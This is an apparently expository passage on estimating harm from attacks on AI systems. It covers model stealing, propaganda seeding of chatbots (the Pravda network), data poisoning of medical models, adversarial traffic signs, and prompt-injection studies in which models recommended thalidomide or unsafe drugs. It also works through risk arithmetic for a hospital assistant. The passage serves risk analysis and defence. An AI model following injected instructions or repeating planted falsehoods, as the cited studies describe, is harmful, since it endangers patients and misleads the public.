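Besides a copied model's accuracy and its usefulness for later attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues describe its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including the same mistakes:

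fidelity = inputs on which the two models agree / all inputs tested

Fidelity is most useful to someone who wants to predict the original model's outputs, such as a clinic testing which claims an insurer's model will approve. The insurer could lose money to that clinic even if the copy is useless as a commercial product.

Published success rates are hard to apply to a particular service. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, of which 47 concerned image classifiers. Only a minority of those 47 explicitly stated their threat model, and some of these did not test the attack under the conditions they described. Results depend heavily on whether the attacker has data like the original training set, and whether the service returns only a label or a probability for every possible answer. The researchers considered work outside image classification too scattered to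 support general conclusions about how to evaluate such attacks, so an analyst has little basis for applying these results to a language model.

Raff and colleagues argue that building a model is often easier than stealing one. They point out that OpenAI licensed an early GPT language model to Microsoft for $1 billion, yet volunteers reproduced much of its ability and released their own version free a year later. If rivals can catch up that quickly without stealing, a thief gains little, and the owner loses only the months of lead that the theft takes away.

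A developer can combine copying with building, although that argument treats them as alternatives. In knowledge distillation, engineers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", normally with the owner's consent. Oliynyk and colleagues note that some distillation methods also work for model stealing. A developer building a rival could use a leading model's answers in place of expert-written examples and do the rest of the work itself. It wouldn't need a faithful copy, and it would save the most where expert answers are expensive. The case for ignoring theft is therefore weaker for the owner of a costly general model than for a hospital that adapted a rented one.

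The loss in either case is not the cost of training, because the owner still has the model. It is closer to:

loss = months by which the copy brings competition forward × monthly profit lost to it

Suppose a company spent $50 million on a model that earns $2 million a month in profit. A copy of the model lets a rival enter the market three months early and take 30% of the profit during those months. The company loses $1.8 million, less than 4% of what it spent on development. It would lose more if the rival also forced it to cut its prices.

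This formula gives zero for the hospital, which sells nothing. If the hospital later licensed the assistant to five other hospitals for a profit of $40,000 a year each, and two of them left a year early to use a copy, it would lose $80,000.

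## Estimating harm from disinformation

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads on purpose. A propagandist can attack a chatbot so that it misinforms other people. He can also use a working chatbot to write false articles, but this is not an attack on the model, because the model is doing what its user asks. He could have hired writers to produce the same articles.

Statistics often mix attacks on models with campaigns that use AI as a tool. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the EU's diplomatic service found AI support in 27% of cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025. That figure covers campaigns that used AI as a tool, so an analyst can't use it to estimate attacks on models.

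One campaign can both use AI to produce disinformation and lead chatbots to repeat it. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, had a network of 167 websites that used AI to generate their content, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and chatbots later repeated the sites' false claims. An estimate of harm from attacks on models should include only the chatbots' answers.

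### Three routes

An attacker can corrupt what a model learns, usually by putting false text where developers will collect it for training. Someone with access to a finished model can also change its parameters directly, though few outsiders have that access. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes planting false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's parameters while maintaining its performance on other biomedical tasks.

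Attackers can also spread disinformation by planting pages for a chatbot to find when it searches the web. Such a page needs only a false claim that the chatbot treats as fact, not the hidden instruction used in an indirect prompt injection. The chatbot stops repeating the claim once it no longer retrieves the page, whereas a model that learned the claim in training may repeat it until someone retrains the model.

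Finally, an attacker can manipulate the systems that decide what people see, such as search engines, news feeds and moderation tools. On X, for example, users write notes to correct misleading posts. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes an analysis of notes that cited a Russian propaganda network, some to debunk its claims and some apparently to justify them. There is less evidence of deliberate attacks on these systems. Raff and colleagues point out that a 2021 survey of attacks on recommender systems documented none outside research.

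### Tay and the cost of embarrassment

In March 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts, an early case of corrupted learning. Tay kept learning from its conversations, so the attackers only had to talk to it. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* records that it had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and apologised.

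Tay's posts harmed Microsoft's reputation because readers could see that a Microsoft product had written them, whether or not anyone believed them. The number of tweets is a poor measure of the loss, because many were presumably harmless and one screenshot in a newspaper could do more damage than a thousand posts that nobody read. A company could estimate its loss by adding up the cost of staff time, the money it spent on the withdrawn product, and the profit lost from customers who left because of the scandal. It should also record the people the posts insulted, because those sums don't include the harm to them.

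### The Pravda network

A false answer about a war or an election can do harm without embarrassing anyone. The best-known attempt to produce such answers is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an estimate cited in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Hardly anyone read them. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. NewsGuard concluded that the network was really aimed at the software that gathers text for chatbots.

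NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on each of 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it used a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

10 chatbots × 15 claims × 3 styles = 450 answers

The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

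The 33% is not the rate that an ordinary user would meet. Someone who asks for misinformation is misusing a working model, and a third of the prompts were of that kind. NewsGuard's report gives no separate rates for the three styles. If none of the 151 false answers came from the malicious prompts, the rate for the other 300 would be 50%. If nearly all of them did, it could be as low as 3%. (It can't be lower, because six chatbots repeated one claim in reply to a leading question and four repeated another in reply to a neutral one.)

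The audit also does not establish where the chatbots got the claims. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's false stories, and some of those 56 debunked the stories. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so the lack of a link in their answers does not rule out the network. But the network copies its material, so a chatbot could have found the same claim in the original source.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, repeated them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. A Pravda site appeared in 34 answers (8%), and the chatbot used it to support the false claim in only four of these.

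Alyukov and colleagues weighed two explanations for chatbot answers that cite the Pravda network. One is "LLM grooming", in which someone floods the web with false claims so that language models will repeat them. The other is a data void, a subject with so few good sources that a search turns up bad ones. They reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations on all sorts of questions. But no chatbot cited the network when asked the three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Chatbots cited it only when asked about narrow claims, most of which reputable newspapers had barely covered.

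This finding is good evidence that the network doesn't crowd out ordinary journalism, but weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, because someone flooding the web would also succeed first where there was the least competition. The finding also doesn't explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited a Pravda site, so it may have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues admit that they can't rule out invention and that their sample is small.

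Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, cites Bloomberg's reporting on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The documents describe a plan for more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. A contractor's plans are evidence of intent but poor evidence of success. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

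Research from 2026 hasn't settled the dispute. The think tank Demos studied how five models handled claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their source. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on subjects that mainstream news had not covered, and argues that adversaries can create data voids as well as exploit them. If so, both explanations may apply to the same answer.

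*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined what four AI assistants said about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate didn't rise before the election, which suggests that the difference between languages comes mainly from how the assistants choose sources, not from a campaign timed for the vote.

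| Study | Answers | Questions | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 15 false claims, a third of the prompts malicious | Claim repeated, even with a warning | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 13 yes-or-no questions, most of them narrow | False claim confirmed | 5% |
| Demos | 3,000 | Claims from one Russian organisation | Claim supported or amplified | About 17% |
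| Global Disinformation Index | 256 | Subjects without mainstream coverage | False or contested claim repeated | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | The Latvian election, in three languages | Hostile-state source cited | 4–35% |

An analyst could make the problem look trivial or overwhelming by picking one of these rates. The rates differ largely because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, for example, 152 of 570 answers stated a falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a warning, so the rate was 27% without the answers that carried a warning and 32% with them. The useful rate for a company is the one measured on the questions its own users ask, in their own languages.

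Counting links to known propaganda sites can undercount propaganda. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained people checked 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried it too. Smaller language models overcounted, because they often misclassified pages that only discussed a claim as endorsing it.

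### Falsehoods in medical training data

The chatbot audits can't separate what a model learned from what it looked up, but an experiment can, because the researchers know what they planted. Alber, Yang and colleagues published one such experiment in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced part of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, with medical falsehoods that another language model had written cheaply. They then compared models trained on the altered and unaltered versions.

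In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the main result of a study in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (the small pieces into which a model breaks text) with falsehoods about vaccines. Harmful content increased by 4.8% after they replaced this 0.001% of the data.

The share is less tiny than it looks, because most of the other text had nothing to do with vaccines. TechSpot reports that the 60 medical topics in the study accounted for about 4.5% of the documents in the Pile, or 0.075% each on average. For a topic of that size, the planted text would be roughly one part in 75 of what the model read on the subject. (This is only approximate, since one figure counts tokens and the other counts documents.)

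The size of the effect is harder to interpret. A "4.8 percent increase" could mean 4.8 percent of the original rate or 4.8 percentage points. If an unaltered model gave 200 harmful answers in 1,000, the poisoned one would give about 210 on the first reading and 248 on the second. TechSpot instead reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% level. Without the matching figure for an unaltered model, an analyst can't tell how many of those errors the poisoning caused.

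The poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on all five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on such scores would have no warning of the poisoning. It would have to test the subjects that an attacker might choose. NYU Langone reports that the researchers' own fact-checking method, which compares a model's statements with a database of medical knowledge, detected 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation.

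None of this shows that anyone has poisoned a commercial medical model. TechSpot describes altered versions of the Pile, and for LLaMA 2 it gives only a calculation of what a similar attack would need, although NYU Langone's account gives the impression that the researchers attacked GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. The researchers could also put their falsehoods straight into the data, whereas an outsider would have to publish them and hope that a developer collected them and didn't filter them out. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, considers its use of a single dataset a significant limitation.

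### From false answers to people who act

To estimate harm to the people who use a system, the analyst has to follow each falsehood through four stages:

people who act = false answers × readers per answer × share who believe × share of believers who act

The audits and the medical experiment measure only the first term. For a ranking or moderation system, that term is the number of false posts it promotes or lets through, and the other terms stay the same.

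Only the wrong answers that the attack added belong in the first term, because models also make errors without being attacked. Tangermann mentions a *New York Times* report that MyChart, a platform that drafts replies to patients, regularly invented details about their conditions. If a model made 30 errors per 1,000 answers before an attack and 50 afterwards, the attack added 20 per 1,000.

Estimates of how many people read disinformation are rare. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine in the EU each month. The researchers multiplied each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news. They used Google Trends to estimate how much of that news concerned Ukraine, converted visits to answers, and estimated how many answers showed Russian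 influence.

This is a sensible start, but every step adds uncertainty. The number of people who use chatbots for news differs from the number of visits they make in a month, and people may ask chatbots about different things from what they search for on Google. An answer can also show Russian influence without being false. If each of the four steps could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16. Chatbot companies could replace much of this guesswork with figures from their own logs, and Alyukov and colleagues ask them to publish such data.

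Whether readers believe a claim depends on how the chatbot presents it. In Alyukov's audit, 30 answers cited a Pravda site without supporting its claim, and a third of these presented the matter as "conflicting reports". Such an answer might leave a reader half convinced, but the audit counts it as harmless. *Generative AI and health misinformation* warns that language models often add scientific-sounding explanations to false health claims, which makes the claims more plausible and easier to remember.

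A company could show a false answer to one group of volunteers and a correct answer to another, measure how many in each group believe the falsehood, and then tell both groups the truth. If 30% of the first group and 18% of the second believe the falsehood, the false answer persuaded 12% of the first group. The other 18% would probably have believed it anyway. The company would have to measure actions separately, because people who say they will stop taking a medicine often don't.

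### Writing a range

There is so little evidence for the later stages that a single figure would be misleading. The analyst should write a low, middle and high value for each stage and note which values are guesses.

At the hospital, the seller of a fake cure might pose as several patients and praise his product in hundreds of messages, hoping that some will enter the monthly training data. One successful attack means every false reply that the retrained assistant sends before staff notice. A nurse has to approve replies about treatment, so the count starts with those that get past her. All the figures are invented:

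| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| False replies sent | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| Readers per reply | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Share persuaded | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of those who buy the cure | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Buyers** | **About 1** | **15** | **240** |

The outer figures are extreme because they assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the analyst can combine the ratios of high to low values like this (ln is the natural logarithm, and exp reverses it):

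combined ratio = exp(√(sum of (ln(high / low))²))

The four ratios are 20, 1.5, 2 and 5. Their product is 300, but the formula gives about 33, which narrows the range to roughly 2–80 buyers. She should keep the wider range if the errors are correlated, as they might be if an unusually convincing reply both persuaded more people and made more of them buy.

She can also use the ratios to see where better information would help most. The number of false replies is the least certain figure, and the hospital can estimate it better by having a second nurse check a sample of approved replies. A survey about belief would cost more and narrow the range less.

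In the middle case, 15 buyers spend $200 each, or $3,000 in all. The hospital spends $5,000 tracing the replies (50 hours at $100 an hour) and $2,000 phoning patients ($20 for each of 100 replies), which brings the total to $10,000. With 2–80 buyers and 20–400 replies, the total would be between about $6,000 and $29,000. These figures leave out injuries to patients who take the fake cure instead of their medicine.

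### Harm to the public

The hospital bears part of the harm from its assistant's false advice, but in other cases nearly all the harm falls on people outside the organisation. ATLAS has a category for this called *Societal Harm*, which MITRE D3FEND defines as harm that reaches the general public or specific vulnerable groups. The category has no unit of measurement, so the analyst has to choose one.

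Suppose that someone plants pages with the wrong closing time for a town's polling stations, and a chatbot repeats it in 5,000 answers, each with one reader. Between 40% and 80% believe it, and between 1% and 10% of those arrive too late to vote. The analyst could record the harm like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss to the chatbot's owner | $4,000 to correct the answer |
| Who else loses | Voters in the town |
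| Harm to them | 20–400 lost votes |
| Basis | False answers counted from logs; other figures guessed |
| Not estimated | Doubts about whether the result was fair |

The estimate should count votes separately rather than convert them to dollars. Any dollar value per vote would be arbitrary, and adding it to the owner's $4,000 loss would make the total look more exact than it is. Leaving the votes out would be worse, because a list that showed only the owner's loss would rank this attack below a two-day outage at the hospital.

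A falsehood may also harm people who did not act on it. If a chatbot persuades parents to refuse a measles vaccine, their children may infect classmates whose families never read the chatbot's answer. The analyst should list these people separately and give their number its own range, because it depends on how the disease spreads as well as on how many parents the chatbot persuaded.

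## Estimating the risk of injury and death

The hospital's totals for fraud, outages and false advice don't include injuries, which are the hardest losses to estimate. Experiments show that attackers can make models give dangerous answers, but there are hardly any records of what happens to people afterwards.

### Recorded deaths and injuries

Two surveys of public databases found no death or physical injury attributed to an attack on a machine learning model. The earlier survey, Tuovinen and Halunen's *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, searched six databases in November 2023, four on AI incidents or weaknesses and two on computer security in general. It counted a case only if a reliable report showed that someone had deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm.

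Six cases met the whole definition. They include Tay, the Shanghai tax fraud, and a suicide video that people got past TikTok's moderation by uploading many different versions. The video may well have harmed viewers psychologically, but the survey doesn't measure this. Another 27 cases partly met the definition, and most were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Tuovinen and Halunen expect they missed some incidents.

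For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three databases in spring 2025 for fatal and nearly fatal incidents of every kind. The results include well over 30 fatal accidents with self-driving or partly self-driving cars, mostly Teslas, although it is often unclear whether the car was driving itself at the time. They also include people who died while following navigation directions and two suicides in which a chatbot's influence was suspected. Tuovinen was not looking for attacks on models and describes none of these incidents as one.

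This is better evidence about cars than about hospital assistants, which were still rare in spring 2025. Millions of cars read road signs, so frequent sabotage would probably have come to light, even though investigators who don't suspect tampering may never check the signs for it.

### From altered stop signs to commercial cars

Researchers have been printing stickers and posters to fool sign-reading models since 2017. A hiding attack stops a model from detecting a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that isn't there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier projects that carried out one or both attacks in the physical world. Only two of the six included tests on a commercial car, each with a single model of car.

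Wang and colleagues tested three of the published hiding attacks on four cars from popular US brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. The cars' software is secret, so the researchers designed each altered sign to fool one of two freely available models and then checked whether it also fooled the cars. Two of the cars could recognise a stop sign and three could recognise a 25 mph speed limit sign, which makes five pairings of car and sign:

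3 attacks × 2 practice models × 5 pairings = 30 set-ups

The team drove past each altered sign three times. The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 set-ups and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when an attack designed on one model was tried on another.

The 6.67% average obscures a serious weakness in one car. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same vehicle, so the rate was 2 in 12 for stop signs and 0 in 18 for speed limit signs. An attacker who could borrow that model of car would test signs on it and use one that worked, so 6.67% is far too low an estimate of his chance of success.

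The many failures may be partly due to cars storing signs in memory. Three of the four cars did so after seeing a sign for only a second. When the researchers then covered the sign for up to a minute and drove past the spot, the dashboard still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work during the whole approach, whereas a fake sign only has to be detected once.

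Suppose that there are m moments during the approach when the car could memorise a sign, and that the attack fools the model with probability f at each one:

chance of hiding the sign throughout = f^m

chance that a fake sign appears at least once = 1 − (1 − f)^m

With a 50% chance of fooling the model at each of five moments, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to published hiding attacks, one that fooled the model in 56.8% of camera frames had a success rate of 6.6%, and another that fooled it in 87.1% of frames had a success rate of 45.1%.

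Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The tests also took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, and a low speed makes it especially hard to hide a sign from a car with memory. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at that speed, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. If a sticker works with 90% probability in each second, it has a 10% chance of hiding the sign for all 22 seconds and a 66% chance of hiding it for four. The low success rate may therefore understate the danger on an ordinary road.

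Appearing attacks have worked much better on commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove production cars past fake signs ten times in each test. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97% of runs.

Both studies scored the dashboard display and not the car's movement, so neither shows that anyone would have been hurt. The driver or the car's other sensors could still prevent a crash. The tests also don't show whether a car would brake sharply for a fake 5 km/h limit, which could cause a rear-end collision.

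A car might also use a map to identify a stop sign that its camera missed. This could not have helped in the tests by Wang and colleagues, because no map records a temporary sign on a car park roof. They found no evidence that the brands they tested combine maps with the camera, so an analyst shouldn't count on this safeguard without asking the manufacturer. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can more easily remove the stop sign, which also deceives human drivers.

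### Injected text in medical advice

Language models have proved much easier to manipulate than cars. For *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 conversations between a patient and a model. They ran each conversation three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without injected instructions, which gave 108 dialogues of each kind. Some instructions promoted a treatment in terms that suited the patient's situation, and others cited invented studies or guidelines.

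The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 dialogues with an injection (94%) and in four of the 108 without one. With an injection, two models gave it every time, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 dialogues. In 75 dialogues, the recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

The researchers then tried the most dangerous case on three leading models of the time. The injected text recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended it in four of five. Lee and colleagues note that later updates could change these results.

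The paper reports success in 33 of 36 dialogues in its most harmful group and 42 of 45 in the next. These figures seem to be swapped, because the paper lists five conversations in the most harmful group, which makes 45 dialogues. The error makes little difference, because the success rates are 92% and 93%.

The attacker's access matters more. In the thalidomide test, malicious code in the patient's browser added the instructions to her message before it reached the model. Someone who controls a patient's browser could also rewrite the reply on her screen, however well the model resisted the instructions. A hospital worried about forwarded documents needs a test in which the instructions arrive in a document.

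Other experiments assume different access. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, the attacker could change the model's standing instructions, which a hospital insider might be able to do but a patient could not. One prompt was an instruction to add ibuprofen and warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding when combined, to the patient's drugs regardless of the case.

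*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the hospital's situation. The researchers instructed the model to recommend a drug covertly or to leave out a sign of disease, placing the instructions in the middle or at the end of clinical notes, or in faint grey text beneath medical images. A patient could forward such a file without knowing what it contained.

### What a clinician would catch

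Lee and colleagues tested the models without a clinician checking the recommendations. Almost any doctor or pharmacist would stop a prescription of thalidomide for morning sickness, so that recommendation, the most alarming result, is probably the least likely to reach a patient. Recommendations of oxycodone for a bad cough or red ginseng for diabetes look less absurd, and a tired nurse might approve them.

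Even experienced people miss errors when they trust the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The 30% error rate was artificial, and a reader who saw that many mistakes at work might stop trusting the product.

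Review works better in other settings. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition errors are accidental and often produce nonsense words that stand out, while an attacker can choose an error that looks reasonable. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something missing. An attacker's instruction to leave out a finding may therefore be more dangerous than one to add a drug.

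Careful review also takes time. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. A reply to a patient is usually shorter than a note, but the hospital's assistant saves only three minutes per message. Checking every draft that carefully could take nurses more time than the assistant saves, so an analyst should not assume that they do it.

A clinician can compare a recommendation with the patient's symptoms and test results. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) proposes a similar check by software, which separates a record's observations from its interpretations and removes any interpretation that the observations don't support. Both checks depend on true observations. If an attacker plants a false blood test result instead of a false conclusion, a dangerous treatment may pass both checks.

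### Industrial and military systems

Tuovinen found more than 50 incidents involving robots, including the self-driving cars. Many of the machines did not use AI, so any deaths they caused are not evidence about attacks on models. Industrial robots typically follow conventional programs, and a surgeon controls a surgical robot remotely.

About 15 incidents involved robotic weapons or other military uses of AI. In almost all of them, a person decided to attack. The possible exceptions are Kargu-2 drones in Libya and KUB-BLA drones that Russian forces used in Ukraine. Tuovinen does not report that an opponent had manipulated the drone's model in either case.

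### Multiplying the safeguards

With no recorded injuries to count, the analyst has to build an estimate from the safeguards between the model's wrong output and the patient. She lists them in order and asks how often each would fail. At the hospital, an urgent message that ends up near the bottom of the queue has three more chances to get attention:

| Safeguard | How it can fail | Failure rate |
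|---|---|---|
| A separate program alerts a nurse to words such as "chest pain" | The patient describes the pain in other words | 10% |
| A nurse skims the bottom of the queue every two hours | She overlooks the message | 20% |
| The patient phones if nobody replies | He decides to wait | 25% |

These rates are invented. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the others neither more nor less likely, the analyst can multiply them:

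10% × 20% × 25% = 0.5%, or one message in 200

But all three safeguards need a nurse. Suppose that 4% of urgent messages arrive when the clinic is so short of staff that nobody responds to the alert, skims the queue or answers the phone. All three safeguards then fail together. Their overall failure rates can still be 10%, 20% and 25%, provided that they fail less often the rest of the time. For the first safeguard, the rate on a normally staffed day is:

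(10% − 4%) / 96% = 6.25%

The same calculation gives 16.7% for the second and 21.9% for the third. The chance that all three fail is now:

4% + 96% × (6.25% × 16.7% × 21.9%) ≈ 4.2%, or one message in 24

That is more than eight times the first answer, although testing each safeguard separately would give the same results as before. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause. A fourth safeguard that also needed a nurse would barely help, while a second person on call might remove most of the risk.

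The formula that always works is:

chance that all fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails when A has failed × chance that C fails when both have failed

The analyst can estimate the later terms by testing the safeguards together, for example by sending a few harmless trial messages on a busy holiday weekend. If she can't test them, she should look for anything that several safeguards share, such as staff, power, a network or the model itself. A nurse who reads only the assistant's summary of a message is a weak check on the assistant, because the same injected text may have distorted both the ranking and the summary.

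Attackers make the problem worse because they can choose when to attack. Staff shortages affect 4% of messages in ordinary use, but someone who wanted to hurt a patient could wait for a shortage, and the chance that all three safeguards fail would then approach 100%. The calculation for the signs has a similar weakness. It multiplies the probabilities for each moment of an approach as if they were independent, but low sun could help the attacker at every moment.

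### Classes of severity

Safeguards determine how often an error reaches someone, but the analyst also needs to record how badly it hurts them. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, sorts possible injuries into four classes:

| Class | Injuries |
|---|---|
| S0 | None |
| S1 | Light or moderate |
| S2 | Severe or life-threatening, but the person will probably survive |
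| S3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal |

Engineers rate the severity of a fault in a particular situation, so a missed stop sign might be S0 in an empty car park and S3 at a busy junction. They separately rate how often the car is in that situation and how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. The three ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements are.

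The classes are useful because people can often agree that an injury belongs in S2 when they couldn't agree on a price for it. But the numbers only rank severity. S3 is worse than S1 but not three times as bad, so averaging them would be meaningless. The standard also covers malfunctions, not sabotage. A car may seldom be at a dangerous junction when a random fault occurs, but an attacker can choose to place a sticker at that junction.

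### The value of a statistical life

Public bodies that compare deaths with costs often use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to reduce that risk by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes rise. The figure is meant to help officials decide whether a regulation or investment, such as a safer junction, prevents enough deaths and injuries to justify its cost. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*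 (2016) also provides for comparable values for preventing injuries.

The $14.2 million figure applies to small risks spread over many people, so it is a poor guide to an attack on one named patient. It is not the price of a particular person, the amount people would accept to be killed, or the compensation a family should receive.

Even its intended use is open to objections. Rich people can pay more for safety than poor people, so a value based on payments could favour protecting the rich. Using one figure for everyone in a country avoids this within that country, but poorer countries would still have lower figures. People may also object more to a risk that a criminal imposes on them than to one they accept with a dangerous job.

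People also disagree about whether the value placed on a life should depend on age. A child who dies loses more years than an adult, and in 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at double the adult rate. It returned to a single value in February 2026 because the double rate had caused legal and fairness problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

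These are good reasons to show the number of expected deaths beside any sum of money, but weaker reasons to leave the sum out, because an analyst who compares costs without giving deaths a monetary value in effect values them at zero.

### Expected deaths at the hospital

Suppose that a patient who is tired of waiting finds wording that moves any message to the top of the queue, and posts it online. The analyst counts all use of the wording until staff block it as one successful attack. By then, people using it for messages about rashes and repeat prescriptions have pushed 24 urgent messages to the bottom of the queue. All three safeguards fail for 4.2% of these urgent messages, so about one patient gets treatment late. The analyst guesses that late treatment is fatal in 2% of cases.

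She makes similar guesses for the other harms. In the middle case for false advice, 15 people buy the fake cure. A fifth of them stop taking a medicine they need, and 0.2% of those who stop die. During a two-day outage, nurses read 24 urgent messages by hand, so only 0.5% of the patients concerned get treatment late. Each fraudulent prescription has a 0.05% chance of killing someone who buys the drugs.

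| Harm | Calculation | Expected deaths | Value at $14.2 million each | Other losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent message ranked low | 24 × 4.2% × 2% | 0.02 | $284,000 | $6,000 |
| False advice to patients | 15 × 20% × 0.2% | 0.006 | $85,000 | $10,000 |
| Outage | 24 × 0.5% × 2% | 0.0024 | $34,000 | $20,000 |
| Prescription fraud | 4 × 0.05% | 0.002 | $28,000 | $10,000 |

The $6,000 in the first row pays for 60 hours of staff time to trace the wording and recheck the queue. The other sums in that column are the earlier estimates. In every row, the value of the expected deaths is larger than the other losses.

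An expectation of 0.02 deaths means about one such attack in 50 would kill somebody. The hospital will not receive a bill for the $284,000, and the analyst shouldn't add any later compensation to that figure.

The value in the first row depends heavily on two assumptions, that the safeguards are not independent and that the fatality rate is 2%. Treating the safeguards as independent would have reduced the value from $284,000 to $34,000. The fatality rate is a guess, and a range of 0.5% to 8% would put the value between $71,000 and $1.1 million. A cardiologist could probably narrow that range in an afternoon by checking how long the hospital's past patients with chest pain waited and what happened to them.

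The table counts only deaths. The analyst lists nonfatal injuries beside it by class, such as lasting heart damage (S2) after late treatment. Stolen records have no row because she has no basis for estimating how often blackmail or exposure leads someone to self-harm, but she notes the possibility next to the $300,000.

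## Estimating how likely an attack is and what it costs the attacker

To turn the loss from one successful attack into an expected loss, the analyst needs the likelihood, which is itself a product:

likelihood = attempts in a year × share of attempts that succeed

Few organisations know how many people attack systems like theirs, because failed attempts often look like ordinary use. The analyst therefore has to combine records of past attacks with an estimate of what an attempt would cost and earn the attacker. She needs this estimate to judge whether next year's attackers will behave differently from past ones.

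### Grades of evidence

MITRE gives each technique in its ATLAS catalogue one of three maturity grades. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, and "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort the catalogue by grade.

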